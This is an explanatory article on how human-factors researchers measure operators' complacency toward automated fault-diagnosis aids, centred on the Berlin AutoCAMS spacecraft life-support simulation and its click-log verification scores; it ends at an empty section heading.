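# Measuring complacency by what operators check in simulated process control

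## What is complacency toward an automated aid, and why count what operators check?

Complacency toward automation is the habit of checking an automated system less than one should when supervising it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first studied it in aviation and later in industrial process control. For a long time they inferred complacency from its results. If a pilot missed a failure of the automation, the investigator concluded that the pilot had stopped paying attention. Between 2006 and 2012, a group around the psychologist Dietrich Manzey at the Technical University of Berlin measured checking more directly. They put small groups of engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft and gave them software that diagnosed its faults. The students had to click to see the raw readings, and the researchers used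 the log of those clicks to measure how thoroughly each student had checked a diagnosis before acting on it.

In supervisory control, a process runs by itself while a person watches over it and steps in when something goes wrong, as in a refinery, a power station or an airliner in cruise. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator that designers hoped to eliminate. Automated aids are meant to help the operator monitor the process and respond to faults. Here, the term means software that detects a fault, names its cause and, in some versions, recommends or carries out the repair.

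Suppose an alarm sounds in the control room of a gas plant, and an automated aid diagnoses a blocked inlet valve on tank 3. The operator can send the repair order shown beside the diagnosis with one click. She can also open the tank's readings herself. If the valve is blocked, the flow meter behind it should read zero. If gas is flowing normally but the tank level reads low, the valve is fine, and a leak or a broken level sensor is more likely. Opening the flow reading would take a few seconds, but she has other work waiting, and the aid has been right every time this month.

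An operator makes a commission error when she follows a wrong recommendation from the aid, for example by sending a repair crew to a sound valve. She makes an omission error when the tank loses gas, no alarm sounds, and she misses the problem because she was relying on the alarm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) links these errors to the aid's two functions, recommending actions and alerting the operator, either of which she can rely on too heavily.

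Complacency is checking or monitoring an automated function less than is appropriate. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced a wider term, automation bias, in 1996 for people who let a decision aid's output replace their own search for and weighing of information. Its usual signs are omission and commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

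Complacency in this sense is something an operator does or fails to do before any error occurs. If she should have opened the flow reading and did not, she was complacent even if the aid was right that the valve had blocked and the repair crew fixed it. When the aid is good, most unchecked diagnoses turn out to be correct. The word "appropriate" is the hard part of the definition, and most of the dispute over how to measure complacency is about who decides what is appropriate and how.

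### Complacency as a missed failure

The term "complacency" came out of aviation safety. In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener asked, in the title of a conference paper, whether it was useful for air safety. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the word, reprints a definition from that paper, which says that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, even though they should prevent accidents. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a 1992 report on cockpit automation by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, still put the word in quotation marks when listing it among the possible costs of over-reliance.

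Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, then reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to spot themselves. Its reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or a low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

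After about 20 minutes under automation, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency. When participants only had to watch the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

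People saw the failures well enough when they had only one task, so the failures were not simply too hard to see. The misses must have come from the way people divided their attention among three tasks. The 2010 review likewise found, across the later literature, that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It also found that experts show complacency as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

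### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not by itself show that an operator was complacent. An operator who has several instruments can look at only one at a time, so she has to sample them. How often she should look at each one depends on how often it goes wrong, how serious a missed fault would be and what she neglects while looking at it. She should therefore look only rarely at a source that hardly ever fails. Some failures will occur between looks, so even an operator who samples optimally will miss some.

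In an invented example, an operator monitors eight instruments, all equally important and equally likely to develop a fault. Each look takes five seconds, so a full round takes 40. A fault shows on its instrument for only ten seconds. If faults begin at random moments, she will look at the right instrument in time for one fault in four. She therefore misses three faults in four while working without a pause, and she could not do better by dividing her looks differently, because an extra look at one instrument means one fewer at another. A colleague who dozed through half of the shift would catch about one in eight. Counts of missed faults would rank the two operators correctly, but a researcher could not tell from either count alone how many misses came from neglect and how many from the limit on how fast one person can check.

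This doubt applies to the 1993 experiment. Participants missed failures when two other tasks competed for their attention, which we would expect of complacent people, but equally of people who sensibly limit how often they check each task. The difference between constant and alternating reliability is harder to explain this way, since both groups carried the same load, and it is good evidence that an unchanging level of reliability lowers detection. But detection scores include no standard for how much looking would have been right, so they cannot show whether the people with constant reliability looked too seldom or the others looked more than they needed to.

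*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* is an attempt to supply such a standard for a simulation of the same type, with several flight tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of allocating attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. In that task, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The modellers then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which gives some support to the idea of complacency. Yet their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them lazy, it should have become less efficient, so the modellers judged the trend inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. Their conclusion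 depends on the penalties they chose, but the standard let them argue about whether people had looked too little, which the detection scores alone did not allow.

Moray calls the standard eutactic sampling, which means looking at each source of information as often as is optimal. By this standard, an operator is complacent if she samples less and sceptical if she samples more. To judge her as either, researchers need a record of what she looked at and some account of what she should have looked at.

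Moray and Inagaki also had a practical worry, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. Aerossurance quotes this passage in an article that also describes a review of accidents and incidents among British railway track workers. In that review, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor, in 75 percent of cases. Some of those classifications may be fair; in one near miss the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. But an investigator who assigns the label after an accident already knows that something went wrong, and seldom has a measure of how much checking would have been reasonable beforehand.

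### Two routes to a wrong repair

When an aid offers a diagnosis, there is a further reason to record what people looked at. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with the aid and half relied on their instruments alone, and the experimenters told everyone that the instruments were 100 percent reliable. The participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, though the aid was very reliable but imperfect.

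Skitka and her co-authors named two ways a person can make a commission error. She may not look for information that would confirm or contradict the aid, or she may have that information and discount it because the computer has already given an answer. In the gas plant, the operator fails to look if she never opens the flow reading. She discounts the information if she opens the reading, sees gas flowing normally and still sends the crew to the valve, perhaps because she suspects the flow meter. She issues the same repair order and makes the same error in both cases.

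Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, argue that only discounting is a decision bias in the strict sense, because only then has the operator obtained contradictory information and still sided with the aid. Following the aid without checking seems to them like complacency in another setting, since failing to verify a diagnosis resembles failing to monitor an automated process. The distinction matters for preventing the error. Putting the flow reading next to the diagnosis might help an operator who did not check it, but would do little for one who read it and still sided with the aid. In that case, a designer would first have to find out why the operator trusted the software more than the meter.

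Counting operators' errors doesn't show how they came to make them. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft in flight. When the aid's information was inaccurate, pilots followed it even though the cues they could feel through the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The pilots didn't have to seek out those cues. They may have felt them and discounted them, or they may have been too absorbed in the display to register them, and their decisions would look the same either way.

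An experimenter can design a simulated control room to record what information operators look at. In the Berlin simulation, each tank level, flow rate and history graph stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and is hidden again after ten seconds. The log records which readings the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order. Drawing on Moray and Inagaki, Bahner and colleagues compared these with a "normative model", the set of readings an operator should check to verify that particular diagnosis. The verification score is the share of that set the operator opened. Opening the full set may not be the optimal amount of checking, but the standard is explicit, and the experimenters set it before anyone makes a mistake.

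The record of checking also provides far more data than the errors do. To observe complacency, an experimenter needs an aid that is nearly always right, so it can give very few wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues had their participants handle 14 faults in the main part of the experiment, and the aid gave a false diagnosis only for the last. Each of the 23 students in the analysis therefore provided only one yes-or-no observation of a commission error. But the researchers recorded the students' checking for every fault that the aid announced, including the long run of correct diagnoses in which complacency would have time to develop.

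Click logs don't show whether an operator took in a reading she opened. She may open the flow reading, glance at it and fail to notice that it contradicts the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues proposed this in 2012 as a further source of commission errors, besides not seeking contradictory information and discounting it, and compared it to "looking-but-not-seeing". A log can therefore show that an operator lacked a piece of information because she never opened it. If she opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, the log can't show whether she discounted the contradictory reading or failed to take it in.

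Even so, the method let researchers answer questions that counts of missed failures had left unanswered. They could measure how much of the evidence operators open before acting on a diagnosis, and what changes that amount, such as having seen the aid fail. They could also test whether the people who check less are the ones who accept a wrong diagnosis.

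## What do participants do in the simulated plant?

Participants sit at a personal computer and look after the air in a simulated space capsule. The capsule's life-support system keeps the air breathable automatically, and participants step in when part of it breaks. The software, AutoCAMS, was developed from a simulation that psychologists built in the 1990s to study how people perform under stress.

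### A simulation built to study stress

Sauer (1997), in his doctoral thesis *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, describes an early version of the simulated plant, which he used at the University of Hull with his supervisors Bob Hockey and David Wastell. Wastell wrote the software, and the European Space Agency paid for part of the research. Sauer had reviewed other psychologists' simulations, including an orange-juice pasteurising plant and a forest fire brigade, and found none suitable. He wanted a plant that keeps changing when the operator does nothing, and several tasks of unequal importance for the operator to manage at once. He also wanted a task that astronauts would take seriously, and doubted that they would enjoy the orange-juice task for a whole mission. Four Canadian astronauts later worked with the simulation during a week in a mock-up capsule, and three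 cosmonauts used it during a 135-day rehearsal of a stay on the Mir space station.

The group renamed the simulation the Cabin Air Management System, or CAMS. *A conceptual framework for designing micro-worlds for complex work domains* (2000) uses it as the worked example of a micro-world, a simplified computer version of a complex job.

Hockey's theory of stress shaped what the software records. In his account, people under strain spend extra effort to protect their main task, and the strain shows in neglected side tasks and less demanding ways of working. Hockey et al. (1998), in *Effects of sleep-deprivation and user-interface on complex performance*, tested this on operators who had gone without sleep. To detect such effects, the experimenters had to record more than whether the cabin air stayed safe. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill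 retention*, describe a log that stores every operator action with its exact time, including each viewing of a history graph. In the six experiments of his thesis, Sauer found that performance on the main task rarely suffered under bad conditions, while the way people gathered information was a good indicator of changing demands. The software therefore already logged what operators looked at before anyone used the log to measure complacency.

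In these early versions, operators diagnosed the faults themselves. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, used a version in which software diagnosed them, and they too analysed which information operators sampled. The Berlin group adopted this automated version, modified it for its experiments, then revised it as AutoCAMS 2.0 and wrote a manual for it in 2008.

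### The plant and its faults

Five subsystems in AutoCAMS 2.0 regulate the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Each has a target range and an automatic controller that works like a thermostat. In Sauer's version, nitrogen starts to flow when the pressure falls below 990 millibars and stops at 1,020. Nitrogen therefore enters the cabin in bursts, and zero flow is normal between them. An operator often has to compare one reading with another to interpret either. The subsystems also affect one another. For example, letting in nitrogen cools the cabin. The designers sped up all these processes so that a fault would develop within minutes.

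AutoCAMS 2.0 has nine possible malfunctions, all in the oxygen and nitrogen lines. A valve can block, leak or stick open, and a sensor or the mixer valve can fail. Each malfunction has its own symptoms. Manzey and colleagues report that for most of them, two to four readings are enough to identify the cause or verify a diagnosis. The most complex faults take more work because two causes can produce the same readings, so the operator has to intervene in the system and watch how it responds.

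When a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and a timer starts. The operator has to work out the cause and select the matching repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she has to control the affected subsystem by hand through another menu, for example by letting in oxygen when the level drops. If she sent the right order, the alarm then turns green and the automatic controllers take over again. If she sent the wrong one, the alarm stays red, and she has to keep the air within its limits by hand until she has found the real cause and the correct repair has run for another 60 seconds.

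### What appears unasked and what takes a click

The automated aid in AutoCAMS is called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent). When the master alarm comes on, AFIRA displays a diagnosis, such as a leak in a particular valve. Some versions also list the steps for controlling the subsystem and repairing the fault, and others carry out all of these steps once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

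The diagnosis appears automatically, but the operator has to call up the evidence for or against it. The tanks, pipes and flow meters are always on the screen, but their readings appear for only ten seconds after a click. The history graph plots a value over the past few minutes, four in the version that Bahner and colleagues used.

In CAMS, the flow meters were visible on the main display, and operators clicked to open the history display and the control panels. The log therefore recorded when someone opened a graph but not when she glanced at a flow meter. AutoCAMS shows each useful reading only after a click, so its log covers all the evidence an operator could use to check a diagnosis. This also makes checking take more time and effort than it would in a control room where all the instruments are always in view. Each reading requires a mouse movement and a few seconds, and the operator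 may have to remember one value while she opens the next.

### The side tasks

While she monitors the plant, the operator has two other jobs. Every 60 seconds she must enter the current carbon dioxide value in a field on the screen, without a reminder. Psychologists call this a prospective memory task because she has to remember to do something at a set time. Manzey and colleagues counted an entry as punctual if she made it within five seconds of the full minute. She must also click an icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, which happens at random moments, roughly twice a minute. The experimenters tell participants that this checks the connection with the spacecraft.

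Both jobs are simple, but it is easy to make the regular entry late or miss it. In the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, participants had to record the oxygen tank's level only once every three minutes. They made 47 percent of the recordings on time and 39 percent late, and missed 13 percent.

The stress researchers used side tasks of this kind to detect strain that the main task would not reveal. In the complacency experiments, the side tasks also create the competing demands under which earlier studies had found that complacency tends to appear. They occur often enough to interrupt a check. In the first 2012 experiment, participants with an aid took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to send the correct repair order after an alarm, depending on the version of the aid. A carbon dioxide entry comes due in about four out of ten 25-second spans, and the connection icon will often appear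 as well. An operator who accepts AFIRA's diagnosis at once has more time for both side tasks.

### Where the versions differ

The table below compares the CAMS used by Sauer and colleagues, the AutoCAMS used by Bahner and colleagues, and the AutoCAMS 2.0 used by Manzey and colleagues.

| | CAMS (2000) | AutoCAMS (2008) | AutoCAMS 2.0 (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature, humidity | oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature, pressure | oxygen, nitrogen (cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature, humidity |
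| Diagnostic aid | none; a written fault-finding guide | diagnosis with a list of steps | diagnosis alone, diagnosis with steps, or full repair after confirmation |
| Alarm | click to acknowledge; some alarms are false | click to confirm, and again to switch off after the repair | comes on with a timer |
| Sign of a correct repair | none; the operator checks for herself | success message | alarm turns green |
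| Regular entry | oxygen tank level every 3 minutes | one parameter every 60 seconds | carbon dioxide every 60 seconds |
| Connection icon | none | about once a minute | about twice a minute |

The lists may describe the same subsystems differently. Nitrogen regulates the cabin pressure, so the 2008 list seems to count one subsystem twice and leave out humidity, which the lists for the earlier and later versions both include.

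In the 2008 experiment, AFIRA sometimes failed to report a fault, and a participant who noticed the problem could use the click that confirms an alarm to switch on the alarm mode herself. If she did not do so before the air reached an extremely critical state, the experimenters counted an omission error. The icon appeared twice as often in 2012 as in 2008, which made checking a little harder, so a difference in checking between the two experiments could come partly from the heavier workload.

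### One fault with a right and a wrong diagnosis

In their second experiment of 2012, Manzey and colleagues used the version of AFIRA that carries out the whole repair after one confirmation. The critical fault at the end of the session involved the nitrogen flow. The flow would have been at its standard level if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right, but it was much lower. The following walk-through uses those readings from the experiment, but the names of the two faults, a leak and a blocked valve, are illustrative.

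Suppose first that the diagnosis is correct. The cabin pressure drops, the master alarm comes on, and AFIRA diagnoses a leak in the nitrogen line, beyond the flow meter. The operator clicks on the flow meter and sees a standard flow, so the valve is letting gas through normally. She then opens the pressure graph and sees that the pressure is hardly rising despite the flow, which fits a leak. She confirms the diagnosis, AFIRA sends the repair order and manages the nitrogen supply for 60 seconds, and the alarm turns green. She would have got the same result a few seconds sooner by confirming the diagnosis without checking anything.

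Now suppose the valve is partly blocked. The pressure drops, the alarm comes on and AFIRA reports the same leak, so the operator can't distinguish this case from a real leak by what the screen shows automatically. She has to click on the flow meter to see that the flow is far below standard, which a leak beyond the meter would not explain. She should then reject the diagnosis, send the order for a blocked valve from the maintenance menu and control the nitrogen by hand until the repair is finished. If she confirms the leak, AFIRA carries out the wrong repair, and in an ordinary run the alarm would stay red.

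The simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected the diagnosis. The experimenters then asked which fault AFIRA had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how those readings related to one another. The log showed that three participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened the nitrogen flow reading. Yet they reported that the flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right. They may have looked at the number without taking it in, as Manzey and colleagues believe, or they may have read it correctly and then remembered what the diagnosis had led them to expect. The questionnaire came only moments after the decision, but it could not completely separate these two possibilities.

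### Training, warning and the planted wrong diagnosis

Participants learn to run the plant without AFIRA before they use it. In the first 2012 experiment, they spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the subsystems and how to identify and manage every possible fault, and then all passed a written test. Bahner and colleagues gave their students a four-hour session of manual practice. This training is necessary for judging complacency, because a participant who could not interpret the flow meter would gain nothing by opening it.

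On the day of the experiment, participants practise with AFIRA. The experimenters tell them that it is highly but not perfectly reliable, and warn them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair. Anyone who skips the checks is departing from an instruction, which makes it easier to call their checking "less than appropriate" here than in most workplaces. However, the warning doesn't include how often the aid fails, so participants can't work out how much checking would be worth their time. They can only follow the instruction or judge from experience, and nearly all of their experience is of correct diagnoses. Some experiments vary this experience by letting half of the participants see the aid fail during practice or at the start of the session.

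In the main session, a fault occurs every six or seven minutes on average. The session lasted 100 minutes in the 2008 experiment, and AFIRA diagnosed eleven faults correctly and failed to report two before giving a false diagnosis at the end. The first 2012 experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes. Participants worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had AFIRA's help in the middle three, except for a comparison group that had no aid. AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly in those three blocks before it gave its first wrong diagnosis.

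In the second 2012 experiment, the wrong diagnosis came after either five or twenty correct ones. Participants who knew the session was about to end might suspect a trick, so the experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks. They actually stopped the simulation after one block for half of the participants and after four for the rest.

A planted wrong diagnosis can reveal reliance on the aid only if participants could have found the true cause without it. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by giving the same fault to the 14 participants who worked without AFIRA. Thirteen of them identified it and sent the correct repair order.

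## How is checking turned into a score?

An AutoCAMS log lists each click and its time. To score checking from the log, researchers need a list of the readings that bear on each diagnosis and a rule for which clicks count. The score is the share of listed readings that the operator opened within the allowed time. The same clicks can look thorough or careless depending on which readings are listed.

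### Which readings bear on a diagnosis

The Berlin group drew up its lists through a task analysis, a step-by-step study of what a person must know and do to complete a job, in this case checking a single diagnosis. For each fault, the analyst must work out what the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs would show if the diagnosis were right, and which of them would differ if something else had gone wrong.

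For each fault, Manzey and colleagues listed the relevant parameters, which are all the readings that are useful in principle for checking the diagnosis. They also listed the necessary parameters, which are the relevant ones an operator needs to be certain whether the diagnosis is correct. Once she has read all of these correctly, the other relevant parameters can only confirm what she already knows.

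The number of necessary parameters depends on how complex the fault is. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium complexity require three or four. The most complex faults, in which two causes produce the same readings, require two readings and two active interventions in the plant.

Suppose oxygen keeps flowing when it should have stopped. The valve may be stuck open, or a defective sensor may be making the controller add more oxygen. The flow meter and the tank level look the same in both cases. The operator can use manual control to close the valve and see whether the flow stops, then open it again and see whether the flow returns. If the valve responds both times, it works, and she should suspect the sensor.

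Manzey and colleagues counted correctly performed interventions as well as readings, so a fault of this kind has four items on its necessary list. An operator who opens both readings but skips both interventions scores 50%. Because the lists are short, the score for any one fault is coarse. Omitting one item lowers it by 50 percentage points on a simple fault and 25 on a complex one. Only averages over many faults give a reasonably fine scale.

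The researchers call the result a normative model of eutactic, or optimal, sampling, but their analysis answers a narrower question than Moray's. It identifies the parameters an operator must open to be certain of a diagnosis, but doesn't establish whether she should be certain every time. The list of necessary parameters is the same whether the aid fails once in ten diagnoses or once in a thousand, and whether the operator is idle or overloaded.

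### The measures

The Berlin experiments used five measures of checking. AVIS stands for automation verification information sampling and AVT for automation verification time.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relevant score (AVIS-R) | relevant parameters the operator opened ÷ all relevant parameters for that diagnosis |
| Necessary score (AVIS-N) | necessary parameters she opened, plus required interventions she performed correctly ÷ all necessary parameters and interventions |
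| Verification time (AVT) | time of her first repair order or decision − time of the master alarm |
| Time per parameter | verification time ÷ number of parameters she opened |
| Clicks per minute | readings she requested in the last 120 seconds before a fault ÷ 2 |

Verification time ends with the first repair order, whether that order is right or wrong. If the aid carries out the repair itself, verification time ends when the operator confirms or rejects the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues also reported fault identification time, which instead runs until the participant sends the correct order. While the aid was working properly, participants who used it got almost every first order right, so the two times were nearly the same and the averages of 21 to 29 seconds roughly apply to both.

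Everything the operator does in that span adds to the verification time, including entering a carbon dioxide value or clicking the connection icon. A long time can therefore mean careful checking or an interruption, and a short one can mean that the operator skipped readings or read them quickly. Verification time and the share of readings opened don't always change together. In the first experiment of 2012, participants with the most automated aid took less time than those with the least automated one, but the three groups with an aid did not differ overall in the share of readings they opened.

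Manzey and colleagues introduced time per parameter when they analysed their results but gave no formula for it. The formula in the table is the obvious interpretation. Their plotted averages are between about three and six seconds. These averages don't show how long a participant looked at each number, because a reading stays on the screen for ten seconds after the click, and the clock also runs while she reads the diagnosis and finds the repair order in a menu. The measure is more useful for comparing the same people across faults. If someone takes longer per reading than she usually does, something in the readings has probably held her attention.

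Between faults, the aid shows no diagnosis, so researchers have no list of readings to compare the operator's clicks with, and they measure clicks per minute instead. Bahner and colleagues reasoned that an operator who opens readings while the aid reports no fault is checking for herself whether the plant is in order. They counted information requests in the last two minutes before each fault and took a low rate as a sign of complacency toward the aid's alarm function. Their analysis used the first nine faults, or 18 minutes of a 100-minute session.

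The two groups averaged about 14 and 19 requests a minute, or one every three to four seconds. Some of those requests were probably for the side task, which required participants to record one parameter every minute. A larger problem is that nobody worked out how many requests a minute would have been enough, so the rate can't show that either group looked too seldom, even though it can show which group looked more often.

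Bahner and colleagues also found no link between this rate and the share of readings that participants opened to verify a diagnosis. Participants who monitored the plant closely during quiet periods were not especially likely to check the aid's diagnoses thoroughly, so combining the two measures into a single complacency score would be a mistake.

### Which clicks count

Clicks started counting at a different point in the 2008 experiment than in the later ones. In 2008, a participant had to confirm each alarm by clicking an icon, and Bahner and colleagues counted only the readings she opened after that click and before she sent a repair order. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues started counting when the master alarm came on.

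If a participant hears the alarm, opens a flow meter, confirms the alarm, opens a tank level and then sends the order, she has opened two readings under the 2012 rule but only one, the tank level, under the 2008 rule. The earlier rule could have lowered some scores. The effect was probably small if most participants confirmed the alarm straight away, which takes one click, but the published averages don't show how long they waited.

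Neither rule counts what the operator looked at before the alarm or what she does after the repair order. If she was already watching the pressure graph when the alarm came on, she may not need to open it again, but the graph will count as unopened if she doesn't. She could also send the order at once and use the 60 seconds of the repair to look at the readings, or wait to see whether the alarm turns green. She would still find out if the diagnosis was wrong, but later, and her score for that fault would be zero. Ordering first is a poor strategy in AutoCAMS, though not an absurd one, because a wrong order adds a minute or more of manual control.

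### One invented fault and three operators

In this invented example, the aid diagnoses a leak in the oxygen line, beyond the flow meter. Five parameters are relevant, and three of them are necessary: the oxygen flow, the oxygen tank level and the graph of oxygen in the cabin. If the diagnosis is right, the meter shows gas passing through the valve, the tank level falls at a matching rate, and the oxygen in the cabin still fails to rise. The matching fall in the tank level confirms that the meter works. The other two parameters, the nitrogen flow and the pressure graph, help show whether the trouble is confined to oxygen, but they can't settle the diagnosis.

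Three operators, Ana, Ben and Clara, each check the diagnosis before they send the repair order.

| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters opened | all five | oxygen flow, oxygen tank level, oxygen graph | oxygen graph, nitrogen flow, pressure graph |
| Relevant score | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Necessary score | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Verification time | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
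| Time per parameter | 6 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

Ben and Clara have the same relevant score, but they are not equally safe. Suppose the diagnosis is wrong and the valve is blocked. Ben sees that no oxygen is flowing and rejects the diagnosis. Clara sees that the cabin oxygen is not rising, which would also happen with a leak, and that nitrogen and pressure are normal, so nothing she has opened contradicts the aid's diagnosis.

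Ana and Ben have the same necessary score, although Ana took twice as long. Her two extra readings may have kept her from making a carbon dioxide entry on time, and they gave her no information that would have changed her decision. If she does this for every fault, Moray might call her sceptical. The necessary score can't show that, because it stops at 100 percent. Both scores also leave out readings that are on neither list, so neither of Ana's scores would have changed if she had also opened the temperature graph.

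Bahner and colleagues treated a relevant score of zero as extreme complacency and a score of one as no complacency. On that scale Ben is somewhat complacent, although he would have caught any wrong diagnosis of this fault. The necessary score corrects this, but it treats any check beyond the minimum as worthless. That assumption would be riskier in a real plant, where an analyst may have overlooked a possible cause, than in a simulation with nine known malfunctions.

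### Sixty percent and 93.5 percent

In the 2008 experiment, participants opened on average 60 percent of the relevant parameters. In the first experiment of 2012, participants with an aid opened on average 93.5 percent of the necessary ones. These figures don't show that the later students checked half as much again, because the two methods score the same checking differently. If everyone in a group checked as Ben did, the group would score 60 percent by the 2008 method and 100 percent by the 2012 method for opening the same readings.

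The denominator probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end of the 2008 session, more than half of the 23 students accepted it without having opened everything they needed to refute it. But the published averages aren't enough to work out how much of the gap is real. That would require the necessary score for 2008 or the size of each list of relevant parameters.

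The tasks and samples also differed. The 2008 average covers 23 students, nine faults and one version of the aid, while the 2012 average covers 42 students, 18 faults and three versions. The 2012 participants had diagnosed faults by hand for 40 minutes just before the aid came on, so they may still have been in the habit of looking at the readings. Their busier side task should have made them check less.

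The label AVIS doesn't prevent the confusion, because its meaning has changed. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported the second of the two 2012 experiments in a shorter form. It uses AVIS, without a suffix, for the share of necessary parameters that operators checked, and presents this as a measure of complacency. The two group averages, 97.4 and 92.0 percent, reappear unchanged in the 2012 article as AVIS-N, under the heading of automation verification. The 2010 paper calls the group with the higher score "less complacent", while the 2012 article calls it "less biased".

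The first 2012 experiment shows the effect of the denominator more clearly, because Manzey and colleagues calculated both scores for the same people, faults and time window. Each of the three blocks with the aid had six correctly diagnosed faults, matched in type and complexity. Over these blocks, the relevant score fell significantly, but the necessary score did not change significantly in any of the three groups.

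If the researchers had used only the relevant score, they would have reported that people check an aid less and less when it is always right, as the theory of complacency predicts. The necessary score alone would have led them to report that operators checked carefully throughout. Using both scores, they could see that participants had cut back only on readings they didn't need. In the terms of the example, people who started out like Ana had become more like Ben. Manzey and colleagues see this as an optimisation of information sampling, since participants reduced the work of checking without harming their diagnoses.

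That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the aid caused the change. Participants met the same kinds of fault in every block, so they had many chances to learn which readings were useful. People who diagnose faults without an aid might stop checking unnecessary readings just as quickly. The comparison group without an aid could have shown whether they do, but the analysis of checking covered only the three groups that had a diagnosis to verify.

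The steadiness of the necessary score also needs some caution, because the score was already close to its ceiling and any change had to show up in a few omissions. If a fault has three necessary items on average, 18 faults have 54, and a score of 93.5 percent means that participants missed an average of three or four items in two hours. The average doesn't show how evenly those omissions were spread across participants.

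In 2008, the relevant score did not change significantly over the nine faults. The sample was about half as large as in 2012 and the run of correct diagnoses half as long, so a decline like the one found then could have gone undetected. For the second 2012 experiment, the researchers reported only the necessary score and verification time. The necessary score would not have changed if participants gradually stopped checking the optional readings.

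### What the clicks leave out

The share of readings opened does not depend on the order in which the operator opened them. One operator may look at the flow meter and the pressure graph, form her own idea of the fault and only then read the aid's diagnosis. Another may read the diagnosis first and then open the same readings to see whether they fit. Both get the same score, although only the second lets the aid's answer guide her search, which is close to what Mosier and Skitka meant by automation bias. The log records the time of each click, so a researcher could analyse the order in which the readings were opened, but not when the operator read the diagnosis, because it appears without a click.

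The share also doesn't depend on how often someone looks. An operator who opens the nitrogen flow three times gets the same credit as one who opens it once. This is reasonable for a value that hardly changes, but an operator who looks at the nitrogen flow once, between two bursts, learns almost nothing about the valve and still gets full credit. One who looks again a few seconds later makes a better check, but the second look adds only to her verification time, not to her share.

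Operators also get full credit for opening a reading without taking it in. Reichenbach and colleagues found five people who accepted the wrong diagnosis with a perfect necessary score, and four of them could not correctly report the readings. The score counted these four people's clicks accurately, but it rated their checking as equal to that of participants who had read the same values, seen the contradiction and rejected the diagnosis.

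## Do operators check more after the aid has failed?

Operators check more after they have seen the aid fail, but mainly in the way that would have caught that failure. The Berlin group warned all participants that AFIRA could go wrong, and let some of them see it go wrong during training or early in the session. Because everyone heard the warning, the experiments can't measure its effect by itself.

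### Wrong diagnoses in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper presented the earliest of these experiments in 2006 and published it in full in 2008. Some of the 24 participants encountered wrong diagnoses from AFIRA during training, while the others were only told in the instructions that it might be wrong. Bahner and colleagues report that the first group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly in the session that followed.

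Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of participants, which would be five of the 24, still accepted a wrong diagnosis later. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any, so the case for the training depends on the difference in checking.

The researchers also looked at what participants did between faults, when AFIRA reported nothing. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses opened no more readings in these periods than the others did. They had become more careful about AFIRA's diagnoses but not more watchful for faults it might miss. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and finding no difference among 24 people is weak evidence, so they ran another experiment that approached the question from the opposite direction.

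### Missed faults in training

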